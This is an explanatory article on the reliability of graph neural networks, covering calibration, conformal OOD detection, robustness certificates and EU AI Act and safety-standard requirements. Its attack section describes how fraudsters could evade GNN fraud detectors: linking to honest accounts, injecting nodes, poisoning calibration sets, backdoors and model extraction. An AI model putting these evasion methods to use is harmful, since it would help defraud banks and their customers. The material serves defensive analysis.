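*Are Graph Neural Networks Miscalibrated?* (2019) found that GNNs were well calibrated on some datasets and badly miscalibrated on others. Later work found that GNNs tend to be underconfident on familiar data, whereas image classifiers tend to be overconfident. In *Understanding and Mitigating Under-Confidence in GNNs from the Final Layer* (2025), Huang, Xu and colleagues trace part of this underconfidence to weight decay, a training penalty that keeps weights small. They prove that weight decay in the final layer acts like dividing the logits by a number greater than 1, which flattens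 the probabilities.

Temperature scaling, the standard correction, divides every logit by a number $T$ that developers choose using labelled held-out data. This changes the model's confidence but never the class it predicts. For example, logits of 1 and 2 give the second class a probability of 73%. Setting $T = 0.5$ doubles the logits and raises that probability to 88%, while $T = 2$ halves them and lowers it to 62%.

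One temperature for the whole network treats all nodes alike. *What Makes Graph Neural Networks Miscalibrated?* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) instead gives each node its own temperature, calculated by a small additional neural network from the node's surroundings. *HoTS* (Tae, Hwang and Lee, 2026) does this with only three learned numbers and an estimate of how many of a node's neighbours share its class. Across 18 networks, the average ECE was 11.43% without correction, 6.04% with a single temperature and 4.79% with HoTS. On three small low-homophily networks, ECE remained between 14% and 16%.

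Even a calibration error of 4.79% is too large for some decisions. In the earlier example of review costs, a review was worthwhile when the chance of error exceeded 0.5%, and a model with that much calibration error can't reliably identify which cases exceed that threshold. Calibration also does little to improve the order in which analysts would review cases. When Tae and colleagues set aside the 30% of predictions with the lowest confidence, accuracy on the rest was 73.60% without calibration and 73.81% with HoTS.

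### A correction fitted to the old network

A temperature that suits one network can be wrong for the next. Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, derives the size of the error for a simple case with two equally common classes and a linear GNN that averages neighbours' features. If the gap between the two logits is $t$, the model's confidence is $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. Its accuracy on the new network is $\sigma(\kappa t)$, where

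$$\kappa = \frac{(2h_t - 1)\,\big(1 + 4h_s(1-h_s)\rho\big)}{(2h_s - 1)\,\big(1 + 4h_t(1-h_t)\rho\big)}$$

Here $h_s$ and $h_t$ are the shares of links in the old and new networks that join nodes of the same class, and $\rho$ measures how clearly the features separate the classes. The model is overconfident when $\kappa$ is below 1.

When $\rho = 1$ and 80% of links in the old network join nodes of the same class, a fall in that share to 60% gives $\kappa = 0.28$, and answers given with 95% confidence are right only 69% of the time. A rise to 90% gives $\kappa = 1.6$, and the same answers are right 99% of the time. Noisier features always lower $\kappa$, so they can only make the model overconfident.

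Dividing the logits by $1/\kappa$ removes the error in this model, but the right temperature is hard to find without labels from the new network. Bahi added feature noise to five real networks. A temperature fitted to the old data reduced the calibration error on four of them but raised it from 14.5% to 20.6% on the fifth. A temperature fitted with labels from the noisy data brought the error to 2.4% or less on all five. A label-free method estimated the model's accuracy on one network as 81% when it was 38%, and the calibration error there rose from 8.5% to 43.2%. After a shift, an operator therefore needs some newly labelled cases before trusting the model's probabilities again.

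### A p-value for unfamiliarity

Conformal prediction avoids probabilities from the model and uses only the ranking of its scores. The operator sets aside $n$ familiar inputs that played no part in building the detector and calculates their OOD scores, $s_1, \dots, s_n$. A new input with score $s$ gets the p-value

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration scores} \ge s}{n + 1}$$

If two of nine calibration inputs score at least as high as the new input, $p$ is 3/10. A low p-value means that few calibration inputs look as strange as the new one.

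The guarantee comes from counting ranks. Suppose that the new input is familiar too, and that all $n+1$ inputs are exchangeable, which means that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to be the highest, the second highest and so on down to the lowest. If it is the $k$-th highest, $p$ equals $k/(n+1)$. The p-value therefore takes each of the values $1/(n+1), 2/(n+1), \dots, 1$ with equal probability, and

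$$P(p \le \alpha) = \frac{\lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. Ties between scores can only raise $p$, so the limit still holds. An operator that flags every input with $p \le \alpha$ will on average flag at most a share $\alpha$ of familiar inputs. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, point out that this works with almost any detector, including one whose inner workings nobody understands.

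Strict limits require a lot of data. The smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 requires

$$\frac{1}{n+1} \le \frac{1}{10{,}000}, \quad \text{that is,} \quad n \ge 9{,}999$$

With fewer than 9,999 calibration graphs, the rule meets the error-rate limit only by never flagging anything. With exactly 9,999, it flags only graphs that score higher than all of them. A laboratory would have to set aside about as many molecules for calibration as the whole CardioTox collection contains.

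### Unlucky calibration sets and many tests

The limit applies to the false-alarm rate averaged over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn, but an operator has only one. With 9,999 independent calibration inputs, the true false-alarm rate exceeds $\varepsilon$ only if none of them falls in the strangest fraction $\varepsilon$ of the familiar population. The chance of that is $(1-\varepsilon)^{9{,}999}$. For a rate of 2 in 10,000 it is about 14%, so roughly one operator in seven would get more than twice the planned rate of 1 in 10,000.

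To be 95% sure that the true rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000, the operator needs about 30,000 calibration inputs, since the number of inputs $n$ must satisfy $(1 - 0.0001)^n \le 0.05$. Bates and colleagues construct p-values that give this kind of assurance for all thresholds at once, but using them sometimes means detecting fewer outliers.

A bank may care more about the share of its flags that are false alarms, since that determines how much of its analysts' time is wasted. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits this share to $q$ on average. It sorts the p-values of $m$ cases and finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $kq/m$, then flags the $k$ smallest. If a bank checks a million cases and wants at most 10% of flags to be false, it can flag 1,000 cases only if the 1,000th smallest p-value is no more than

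$$\frac{1{,}000 \times 0.1}{1{,}000{,}000} = \frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

so it again needs at least 9,999 calibration cases. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure still works when all the p-values depend on the same calibration set.

Other ways of combining conformal p-values do not keep this guarantee. If the calibration set happens to be unusual, every p-value is wrong in the same direction, and a test that adds them up compounds the error. Fisher's method, a standard way to test a whole batch for outliers, should give false alarms 5% of the time at its usual setting. In one analysis, the rate was 20.5% when the batch was three times as large as the calibration set. A hospital that wants to know whether its patient population has changed can't safely use this method with conformal p-values without adjusting the test.

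### Only one error is bounded

Conformal calibration limits how often a detector rejects familiar inputs, but not how often it accepts unfamiliar ones. At a 5% setting, a detector that assigned random scores would reject 5% of familiar inputs, as guaranteed, but would also accept 95% of unfamiliar ones.

A stricter limit on false alarms also makes misses more common. The detector in the earlier bank example caught 74% of OOD cases when it rejected 5% of familiar ones. Under the same bell-curve assumption, it would catch only about 8% if the bank allowed one false alarm in 10,000 familiar cases. The bank could then truthfully report a proven error rate of 0.01%, because that rate counts only false alarms, even though the monitor would miss more than 90% of OOD cases.

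The term "false positive rate" can also mislead, because it refers to two different errors. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal graph-level out-of-distribution detection with adaptive data augmentation*, say their method controls the rate at which the detector flags familiar graphs. The FPR95 figures in the previous section measure how often a detector accepts unfamiliar inputs, which this method does not limit.

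### CGOD for whole graphs

The method, CGOD, starts from a pretrained detector. It makes several altered versions of each graph's representation, scores each one and combines the scores, so that one misleading score has less effect. CGOD learns which alterations to make, favouring versions that differ from one another but get consistent scores. Cai and colleagues use one set of familiar graphs to train this step and a separate set to supply the calibration scores. CGOD then rejects a graph if its p-value is strictly below $\alpha$, so a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes 10,000 calibration graphs instead of 9,999.

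The two sets have to be separate because a detector usually gives lower scores to graphs it has trained on. Using those graphs to set the threshold as well would make it too low, so the detector would reject too many new graphs of a familiar kind.

*On the Temperature of Bayesian Graph Neural Networks for Conformal Prediction* (2023) notes that graphs drawn independently from one population are exchangeable. A random sample from a molecular library meets this condition, but a laboratory's next batch may not. Chemists who find a promising molecule often make dozens of variants, so one month's molecules can all come from a few families. If those families have high scores, CGOD will reject far more than a share $\alpha$ of the molecules, even if the laboratory considers them familiar.

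Some methods relax the exchangeability condition. If developers know how the mix of inputs has changed, they can give more weight to calibration examples that resemble the inputs that have become more common. *ConfHit* (2026), which applies conformal methods to generated designs, cites such extensions. The weights depend on how common each kind of input was before and after the change, which developers usually have to estimate. *Conditional Prediction ROC Bands for Graph Classification* builds a local calibration set for graphs and needs exchangeability only locally. Its guarantee covers the classifier's accuracy curve but not the rejection of OOD graphs.

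A detector that keeps learning during operation stops producing the scores on which its threshold was calibrated. D2GO, for example, uses incoming graphs to update its lists of familiar and unfamiliar examples, then adjusts its scores to match. Cai and colleagues point out that any guarantee would have to account for these updates.

### Nodes in a growing network

For nodes, conformal methods mostly return a set of classes that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. A clear case of fraud gets the set {fraud}, and an unclear case gets {ordinary, fraud}. In a fixed network, an operator can make the guarantee hold by choosing the calibration nodes at random from the same pool as the test nodes. The nodes still influence one another, but the random choice makes the two groups exchangeable.

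New nodes upset this by changing their neighbours' values. In the four-account network from the first section, D had a value of 4.5 after one round of message passing. If a new account making 12 payments an hour deals with D, D's value becomes (6 + 3 + 12)/3 = 7. If D is a calibration account, its stored score is now out of date, and it is no longer fair to compare the new account's score with it.

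In *Conformal Inductive Graph Neural Networks*, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2024) recalculate every calibration score on the current network each time it grows, and update the threshold accordingly. They prove that this restores the guarantee if every order of node arrival is equally likely. The guarantee holds whether the system makes its prediction for a node on arrival or months later.

That condition is hard to meet. A network whose nodes could have arrived in any order is either empty or dense, meaning that its links increase with the square of the number of nodes. A bank with ten times as many customers would have a hundred times as many links between them, but real networks are much sparser. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski therefore also cover networks in which the links could have arrived in any order, by giving calibration nodes different weights. Neither version of the guarantee covers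 a change in behaviour. If fraudsters adopt a new method in November, the accounts they open then differ from those opened in March, and recalculating cannot make the two groups exchangeable.

A guarantee can hold and still be of little use. If 2% of accounts are fraudulent, a model that always returns {ordinary} is right 98% of the time and meets a 90% target, yet it detects no fraud. If an account belongs to a class missing from the training data, no set the model can return contains the right answer.

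With labelled examples of fraud, an operator can limit the other error as well. *CRC-SGAD* (2025) uses prediction sets to bound both missed anomalies and false alarms, and its tests cover four datasets and five detection models. The bound on misses is calculated from anomalies already labelled, so it applies to future anomalies of the same kinds but not to kinds of fraud that nobody has seen.

### Why misses are harder to bound

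Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that, in several settings, no method can be guaranteed to learn to detect OOD inputs without assumptions about the OOD data. They used the theory of probably approximately correct learning, in which a guarantee means that enough training data will bring a learner close to the best achievable result with high probability.

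A detector that accepts most familiar inputs also accepts any unfamiliar input that falls in the same region. Familiar data can show where familiar inputs lie, but not where unfamiliar ones will appear. If all the unfamiliar inputs fall inside the accepted region, the detector misses every one, and no amount of familiar data would have revealed that the region needed a different shape.

Overlap between the ID and OOD populations sets a firmer limit on detection. If the same molecule can be either ID or OOD, as could happen in the UB-GOLD tests that vary the protein, every detector must give it the same score in both cases.

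Fang and colleagues note that some conditions of their theorems may not hold in practice, so positive results are still possible. Learning becomes possible, for instance, if the populations don't overlap and there are only finitely many possible inputs, since enough data would include all the familiar ones. This is little help for graphs, because even 20 nodes form 190 pairs, each with or without a link, which allows $2^{190}$, or about $10^{57}$, networks.

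A more useful assumption is that OOD inputs are not too concentrated. Suppose developers can sample a broad reference population, such as randomly generated molecules, and that no kind of input is more than $b$ times as common among OOD inputs as it is there. If the detector accepts a share $a$ of the reference population, then

$$\text{share of OOD inputs accepted} \le a \times b$$

If a detector accepts 0.1% of random molecules and $b$ is 20, it accepts at most 2% of OOD ones. Developers can measure $a$, but they have to assume $b$. They can also narrow the problem by training on examples of the OOD inputs they expect. NODESAFE became much better at detecting Twitch users from other countries after training with English users as OOD examples.

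*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learning. The strict definition requires one amount of data to be enough for every problem of a given type, while the weaker one lets the amount depend on the problem. But an operator doesn't know in advance which OOD inputs it will face, so it can't tell whether it has collected enough data.

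### What an attacker can change

An attacker deliberately violates the assumption about concentration by sending only inputs that the detector accepts. Message passing also lets an attacker affect a node without changing that node's own features. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (Dai, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes attacks that add malicious nodes to a graph to obtain a chosen prediction, and others that change the training graph too slightly for an operator to notice.

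In the four-account network, D has a value of 4.5 and a 90% probability of being fraudulent. If D also deals with A and B, the new links connect every account to every other, and all four end up with the average value, 3, so the model can no longer distinguish them. D's probability falls to 82%, while A's and B's rise from 73% to 82% even though their own features haven't changed.

The change that made D look more honest to the classifier also raises its detection score, the energy, from −4.6 to −3.2, so a detector with a threshold of −4 would now flag it as unusual. A detector can therefore make an attack harder, but an attacker who knows about both the classifier and the detector can look for changes that get past both.

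An attacker can also add nodes to the graph. Opening new accounts may be easier than altering existing ones, and the attacker chooses the new accounts' features. Poisoned training data alter the model itself. In a backdoor attack, the poisoned examples teach the model to give the attacker's chosen answer whenever a particular pattern appears. The model can behave normally on everything else, so an ordinary accuracy test won't reveal the backdoor.

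Keeping the model secret gives limited protection, because an attacker can train a copy that behaves like the original. Dai and colleagues describe this attack, called model extraction, as a stepping stone to other attacks. The attacker can then test changes on the copy without setting off the operator's alarms. Explanations of a model's predictions can help developers find an attack, but attackers can also mislead explanation tools.

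### Why adaptation breaks exchangeability

The conformal guarantee depends on a new input being equally likely to take any rank among the calibration inputs. An attacker who sees which payments go through and adjusts the next one is choosing its rank, so this condition no longer holds. If the attacker learns to stay below the threshold, the p-value will always be high, even for fraudulent payments.

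The guarantee never covered that payment, because it limits only how often the detector rejects familiar inputs. But an attacker can also break that limit by creating links to honest customers after calibration. These links can raise the customers' scores, and the detector may then reject many more than a share $\alpha$ of them. Recalculating the calibration scores won't fix this if the attacker targets new customers and leaves the calibration accounts alone.

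An attacker can also target the calibration data. With 9,999 calibration inputs and a false-alarm limit of 1 in 10,000, the detector flags only inputs that score above all of them. If a single fraudulent account with an extreme score gets into that set, the detector stops flagging anything less extreme. With 99,999 inputs, it takes ten such accounts to do the same damage. Undetected fraud in a bank's records can have this effect by accident. A larger calibration set is safer only if somebody checks the highest-scoring cases before the set is used.

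### Certificates from randomised smoothing

A robustness certificate is a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter a particular answer. It covers even the worst change an attacker could find within that limit, so it doesn't need exchangeability. Randomised smoothing can provide certificates for models too complex to analyse directly.

In the simplest version for graphs, the operator makes many copies of the network and deletes each link in each copy with probability $d$. The GNN classifies the node in every copy, and the class with the most votes is the answer. Let $v$ be the share of votes for that class, and suppose an attacker adds $r$ links. In any one copy, all $r$ of them disappear with probability $d^r$, and what remains is the same as a random copy of the original network. The class therefore keeps at least a share $v d^r$ of the votes, and the answer can't change as long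 as

$$v\,d^r > \frac{1}{2}$$

If the attacker instead removes $r$ links, a copy of the original network also lacks all of them with probability $d^r$. The votes for other classes can therefore grow from $1 - v$ to at most $(1-v)/d^r$, and the answer is safe while this bound is below one half.

The table applies both formulas to a node with ten links and a vote of 99%. These are calculated limits, not test results.

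| Chance of deleting each link | Links left, on average | Added links the answer can withstand | Removed links the answer can withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 80% | 2 | 3 | 17 |
| 90% | 1 | 6 | 37 |
| 95% | 0.5 | 13 | 76 |

The limits count links anywhere in the network, not only the node's own. Each row covers additions alone or removals alone, and a mixture of the two has a lower limit. The last column also applies to tampering that has already happened, because undoing an attacker's additions means removing links from the current network, the only one an operator sees. If the vote on that network is 99% at a deletion rate of 90%, removing any 37 of its links would not change the answer.

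The protection reduces accuracy. At a deletion rate of 90%, a node with ten links loses all of them in 35% of the copies, leaving the GNN with only the node's own features. If those features are enough to classify the node, the vote stays near 99% and the certificate is strong, but a graph model is hardly needed. When the links matter, the predictions vary across copies, and a 60% vote at the same deletion rate can withstand only one added link. Certificates are therefore weakest for the nodes whose classification depends most on the graph.

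Smoothing also takes more computing, because the operator has to estimate $v$ by running the model on a sample of copies. If the model gives the same prediction for all 1,000 copies in a sample, the operator can be 99.9% confident that $v$ is above 99.3%. If each run took 73 milliseconds, the limit that BRIGHT met for 99% of its predictions, running the copies one after another would take 73 seconds, far too long for a customer at a checkout. Running them in parallel would be faster but would take just as much computing.

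Randomly adding links as well as deleting them can protect against a wider range of changes, but in a sparse network even a low rate of addition creates many false links relative to real ones. For example, a network of 1,000 accounts with ten links each has 5,000 links among 499,500 possible pairs. Adding each missing link with a probability of 1% creates nearly 5,000 false links, so about half the links in every copy would be false.

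The certificate covers new accounts by counting their links. In a message-passing model, an account with no remaining links can't affect any other, whatever its features, so opening one account with six links counts as adding six links. Opening ten accounts with ten links each counts as adding 100, well beyond every limit for additions in the table. The certificate doesn't cover changes to the node's own features or to the training data, and a certified answer can still be wrong.

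### Attacks on the detectors themselves

An operator can smooth a detector in the same way, by letting the copies vote on whether to accept or reject a node. The formulas then give a minimum number of links that an attacker would have to add or remove to turn a rejection into an acceptance. This protects against tampering with an input that the detector would otherwise reject, but not against a new kind of fraud that it accepts from the start.

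Detectors that average scores over neighbours give attackers an obvious way to evade them. In the earlier example, GNNSafe accepted a mule account because its two neighbours were honest customers. A fraudster could create such links deliberately, and wouldn't need to understand the formula to notice that accounts with ordinary contacts stay open longer.

Several designs reduce the influence of suspicious neighbours, but they are meant to handle OOD nodes, not deliberate attacks. Cai and colleagues describe two, LMN and OODGAT, that estimate which nodes are OOD and weaken the messages between those nodes and the rest. A wrong estimate affects both the node's representation and its detection score, so an attacker who makes a malicious node look in-distribution would benefit from both errors.

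When training data is contaminated, GraphDE estimates which examples come from outside the expected distribution and gives them less weight. DMGNN, a defence against backdoors, uses explanations of the model's predictions to find and remove the pattern that triggers the attack. A detector can also use conformal p-values to measure how far an incoming graph departs from clean ones and to limit false alarms on clean graphs. Like every conformal detector, it has no guaranteed rate of catching attacks.

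The tests in the previous section give little evidence about any of this, because none includes an attacker who knows the detector and adapts to it. The closest is the UB-GOLD experiment in which most methods became less accurate after OOD graphs entered the training data. Those graphs were ordinary members of the test collections, whereas an attacker would choose the most damaging ones, so the measured loss of accuracy is more likely to understate the risk than to exaggerate it.

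## What do laws and standards already require?

The EU's AI Act is a general law that does not mention graph neural networks, and none of the major AI standards has graphs in its title. Suppliers of graph systems therefore have to work out how general rules apply to their systems. Most of these rules require a description of where the system is meant to work and some monitoring once it is in use, but few limit how often it may fail.

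### No category for graphs

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026. Among other things, it added a list of technologies for notified bodies, the outside organisations that check whether certain AI systems comply with the Act. A notified body has to state which technologies it is competent to assess. The list has separate codes for systems that process structured data, signals and audio, text, or images and video, and for those that learn from their environment.

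There is no separate code for graphs, so a GNN would probably count as a system for structured data, along with models that read tables of independent rows. A body could therefore qualify to assess a GNN without any experience of models in which one input can affect the result for another.

The major AI standards also include none specific to graphs. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, lists these standards as of July 2026. Computer vision and language processing each have an evaluation standard in development, but the closest standards for graphs are the ISO/IEC 24029 series, which covers the robustness of neural networks in general.

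### What the AI Act demands of high-risk systems

The Act's main safety duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. They fall mostly on the provider, the organisation that develops a system or markets it under its own name.

Article 9 requires a risk-management process that runs for the system's whole life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the system against metrics and probability thresholds that suit the intended purpose. The provider chooses these metrics and thresholds itself, but must do so before testing.

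Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically, so that investigators can trace situations in which it created a risk. For many models, storing each input and output is enough to reproduce a prediction. For a GNN, a bank would also have to store the account's ego-graph at the time of the prediction, because the neighbouring accounts may change before anyone investigates. The Act does not specify logging requirements at this level of detail.

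Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people in charge be able to notice anomalies and unexpected performance, override an output and stop the system safely. They must also be aware that people tend to trust automatic outputs too much. These requirements come close to mandating a warning about out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, because a reviewer who sees only a score of 99% can't tell that the input is unfamiliar. But the article doesn't specify a method, and a provider might argue that a chart of average scores is enough, although such a chart would have missed the changed alerts in KONTOGRAPH.

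The European Commission's *Article 15* bears most directly on unfamiliar inputs. It requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. A system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those in its environment. It allows backup or fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this, so a detector that passes unfamiliar cases to a conventional solver or a human reviewer would fit the article well, though the article doesn't require one.

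Under Article 15, the provider must declare the system's accuracy and the accuracy metric in the instructions for use. That figure can depend heavily on the test data. In the Munich study of power grids, one GNN's typical voltage error was about six times as large on unseen grids as on known ones. Article 15 does not specify which kind of grid the declared figure should describe. Article 13 partly addresses this by requiring the instructions to mention known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy. A provider that knows about the sixfold difference would therefore have to warn its customers that accuracy could be lower on new grids.

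Article 15 also lists several kinds of attack, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to make the model make mistakes. Opening new accounts to change a neighbour's score fits the second description, though the article does not mention attacks through links. Under the 2026 amendment, a high-risk system that meets certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products, also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements.

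### Which graph applications are high-risk?

Under the EU AI Act, a system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product. Annex III lists the uses. According to the text in Statewatch's *Annex I*, the list includes systems used in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but only if they are safety components.

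The 2026 amendment redefined "safety component" as a component whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects such as convenience or performance optimisation do not qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives draft examples in which a system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights is high-risk, but one that only analyses traffic flow and doesn't directly trigger changes is not. A model like CoLight would therefore be high-risk if a city used it to control real junctions. The Commission notes that a malfunction in a related system, which gives some road users priority, could cause gridlock and obstruct ambulances.

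The electricity examples are harder to apply. The Commission includes systems that detect anomalies in grid data to support decisions about critical functions, such as grid stability or shutdowns. It excludes systems that detect anomalies for a human operator to check, and those that warn a control centre of a coming outage as one of several safety measures. It also excludes supervised forecasts of grid imbalances, although it acknowledges that their errors can affect grid stability.

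A GNN that screens possible line failures could fit either group. It supports decisions about grid stability, but if a conventional solver rechecks suspect cases, the GNN is only one measure among several. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) would not settle a dispute, because they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

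The new definition could also discourage monitoring. A learned OOD detector that stops a grid model from acting on unfamiliar states seems to be a safety component, because its purpose is to reduce risk. If the grid model's only purpose is to cut costs, it is high-risk only if its failure would endanger people. Adding the detector could therefore subject a utility to duties it would otherwise avoid.

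The table applies the Act to the applications described earlier. The entries are readings of the text, not official decisions.

| Application | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Traffic-light control** | High-risk | Safety component in road traffic |
| **Power-grid calculations** | Depends on their role | Only safety components of electricity supply count |
| **Diagnosis from brain scans** | High-risk if the device needs outside assessment | Part of a regulated medical product |
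| **Automated driving** | The four articles don't apply directly | The Act leaves vehicles to their own safety laws |
| **Payment fraud and money laundering at banks** | Not high-risk | Credit scoring is on the list, with an exception for detecting financial fraud |
| **Network intrusion** | Usually not high-risk | A system used only for cybersecurity has no direct safety function |
| **Antibiotic discovery** | Outside the Act if solely for research | Exemption for scientific research and development |
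| **Weather and travel times** | Not high-risk in themselves | Neither use is on the list |

The fraud exception and the research exemption both depend on the system's purpose. If a bank used the same graph of shared phones and addresses to decide who gets a loan, the system would be high-risk. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text of the research exemption, which covers AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A hospital that used a research model on patients could not rely on this exemption.

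Only a few of the Act's articles apply to products in Section B of its product list, which includes vehicles and aircraft. This is surprising for automated driving, given the physical danger. EU lawmakers must instead take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when they write rules for those sectors. The 2026 amendment also moved machinery to Section B and required the Commission to add matching requirements to machinery law by August 2028.

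### Late dates and missing standards

The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as traffic control, and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products, such as medical devices.

Systems already on the market by then, and new units of the same type and model, are exempt from the duties until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This rule is poorly suited to GNNs because their inputs can change while their design stays the same. A grid model sold in November 2027 could keep the same design for ten years while the operator adds lines, solar farms and batteries. Its inputs would drift out of distribution without triggering any new legal duty.

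One reason for the delay was a shortage of harmonised standards, the technical documents that turn the Act's general wording into procedures. A provider that follows them is legally presumed to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

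To publish standards faster, CEN and CENELEC (2025), the two bodies responsible, adopted an exceptional procedure. If a draft gets a positive result in its public enquiry, they can publish it without the usual final vote and leave the comments for the next version. They could therefore publish a draft that treats all inputs as independent without changing it, even if an expert objects to that assumption.

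The standards that matter most for unfamiliar inputs are far behind the law's original timetable. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a project page of the German standards institute, gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for a separate project on robustness and for the part on accuracy. That is two days after the high-risk duties were originally due to apply.

CEN and CENELEC's May 2026 draft, *AI Risk Management*, is further along. It defines risk in terms of the probability and severity of harm, and requires providers to set objective criteria for how much risk is acceptable, but does not specify acceptable levels itself. A grid company, for example, would use the draft's procedure to set its own limit on how many unfamiliar states its monitor may miss.

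### Aviation comes closest to requiring OOD detection

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in 2024. The paper covers Level 1 systems, which assist a human, and Level 2 systems, which work with a human as a team. More autonomous systems are classed as Level 3.

The paper asks applicants to define the operational domain, meaning the conditions in which the whole system is intended to work, such as daytime landings on paved runways. Applicants then translate this into an operational design domain (ODD), which sets conditions on the model's inputs, such as image brightness and camera angle. During operation, the system should check that its inputs stay within the ODD, in both range and distribution, and alert the user when they do not.

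Distribution matters especially for graphs. An ODD for a GNN could limit every feature, the number of nodes and the number of links per node, and still allow the rewired networks on which every detector failed in the tests by Cai and colleagues. An applicant who promised to monitor the distribution of links would struggle to do so with current methods.

EASA's concept paper is guidance. In November 2025 the agency took a step towards formal rules by proposing to turn the paper's approach into detailed specifications for trustworthy AI at Levels 1 and 2 (Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07). Some articles of the EU's main aviation law already carried a duty to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account, and in July 2026 the EU extended that duty to seven more articles.

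Under the certification guidance for large aeroplanes, a failure that could destroy the aircraft should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. This target applies to the aircraft's systems as a whole rather than to a model alone, so designers can meet it partly through backups that don't depend on the model.

### Failure rates in functional safety

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, sets the most explicit numbers. It applies to safety functions, such as closing a valve when the pressure gets too high. Engineers assign each function one of four safety integrity levels based on how much it must reduce risk. Each level has one number for functions needed no more than once a year and another for those needed more often or all the time.

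| Integrity level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

A level 2 function in continuous use may therefore fail dangerously at most once in a million hours, or about 114 years. Published graph detectors fail far more often than the standard's limits allow. If each OOD node in the small citation networks had required a safety function to act, NODESAFE without OOD training examples would have failed at least 22% of the time, more than twice the 10% limit for level 1.

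The comparison is only rough, because engineers calculate these rates mainly from random hardware failures. They can estimate how quickly a relay wears out from thousands of other relays. Software fails because of design faults, which produce the same error whenever the same conditions return. The standard deals with these faults by requiring stricter development methods at higher levels. A GNN's wrong prediction for a new type of molecule is this kind of failure. Running the model on two computers would protect against a broken processor but not against the wrong prediction, because both copies would make it.

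The 2010 edition contains little guidance on machine learning. One of its tables recommends against using AI to correct faults at level 2 and above, but this is a narrow use.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, is meant to fill this gap. It classifies AI by whether existing safety standards can cover the technology fully, only with additional measures, or not at all, and by how much the AI influences safety. A GNN that decides when to disconnect a power line has direct influence, while one that only suggests cheaper generator settings has much less, provided that separate protection works regardless of what the GNN suggests. The report describes methods but contains no binding requirements. Its successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, was still in development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité.

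### Road vehicles

ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise from a function's limits, even when it works as designed. For example, the trajectory predictor LaneGCN made errors on altered roads without any fault in the hardware or code.

Under ISO 21448, a manufacturer describes the operational design domain (ODD) and looks for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour. It classifies possible situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. It addresses known hazards by changing the design or restricting use. It can only search for unknown hazards through varied testing and by collecting data after the cars are on sale. The manufacturer must also set and justify a criterion for acceptable risk, because the standard provides no universal figure.

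ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for AI in vehicles. It covers safety requirements for the model, the choice of training data, the evidence that the model is safe enough and monitoring during operation. Under either document, a manufacturer could use a predictor that fails on unfamiliar roads, but would have to show that the car recognises such roads, stays off them or remains safe despite the error.

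### Toxicity prediction and medicine

Chemists adopted the idea of a limited domain long before the AI Act. In 2004, members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed on five principles for models that predict a chemical's effects from its structure. The third is that a model should have "a defined domain of applicability", meaning the kinds of chemicals for which it predicts reliably.

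The simplest applicability domain is a list of ranges. If the training molecules weigh between 100 and 500 units, a molecule that weighs 620 is outside the domain. Other methods measure how far a new molecule is from the nearest training molecules, or how dense the training data is around it. Ranges are easy to explain, but they can contain large regions with no training data, so a molecule with a new scaffold may still fall inside them.

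Under REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals, a company may submit a model's prediction instead of a laboratory test only if the model is scientifically valid and the substance falls within the model's domain. The company must also document the method and show that the result is adequate for the purpose. REACH is stricter than the AI Act in one respect, because the company has to justify using the model for each substance and can't rely on a general description of the intended use.

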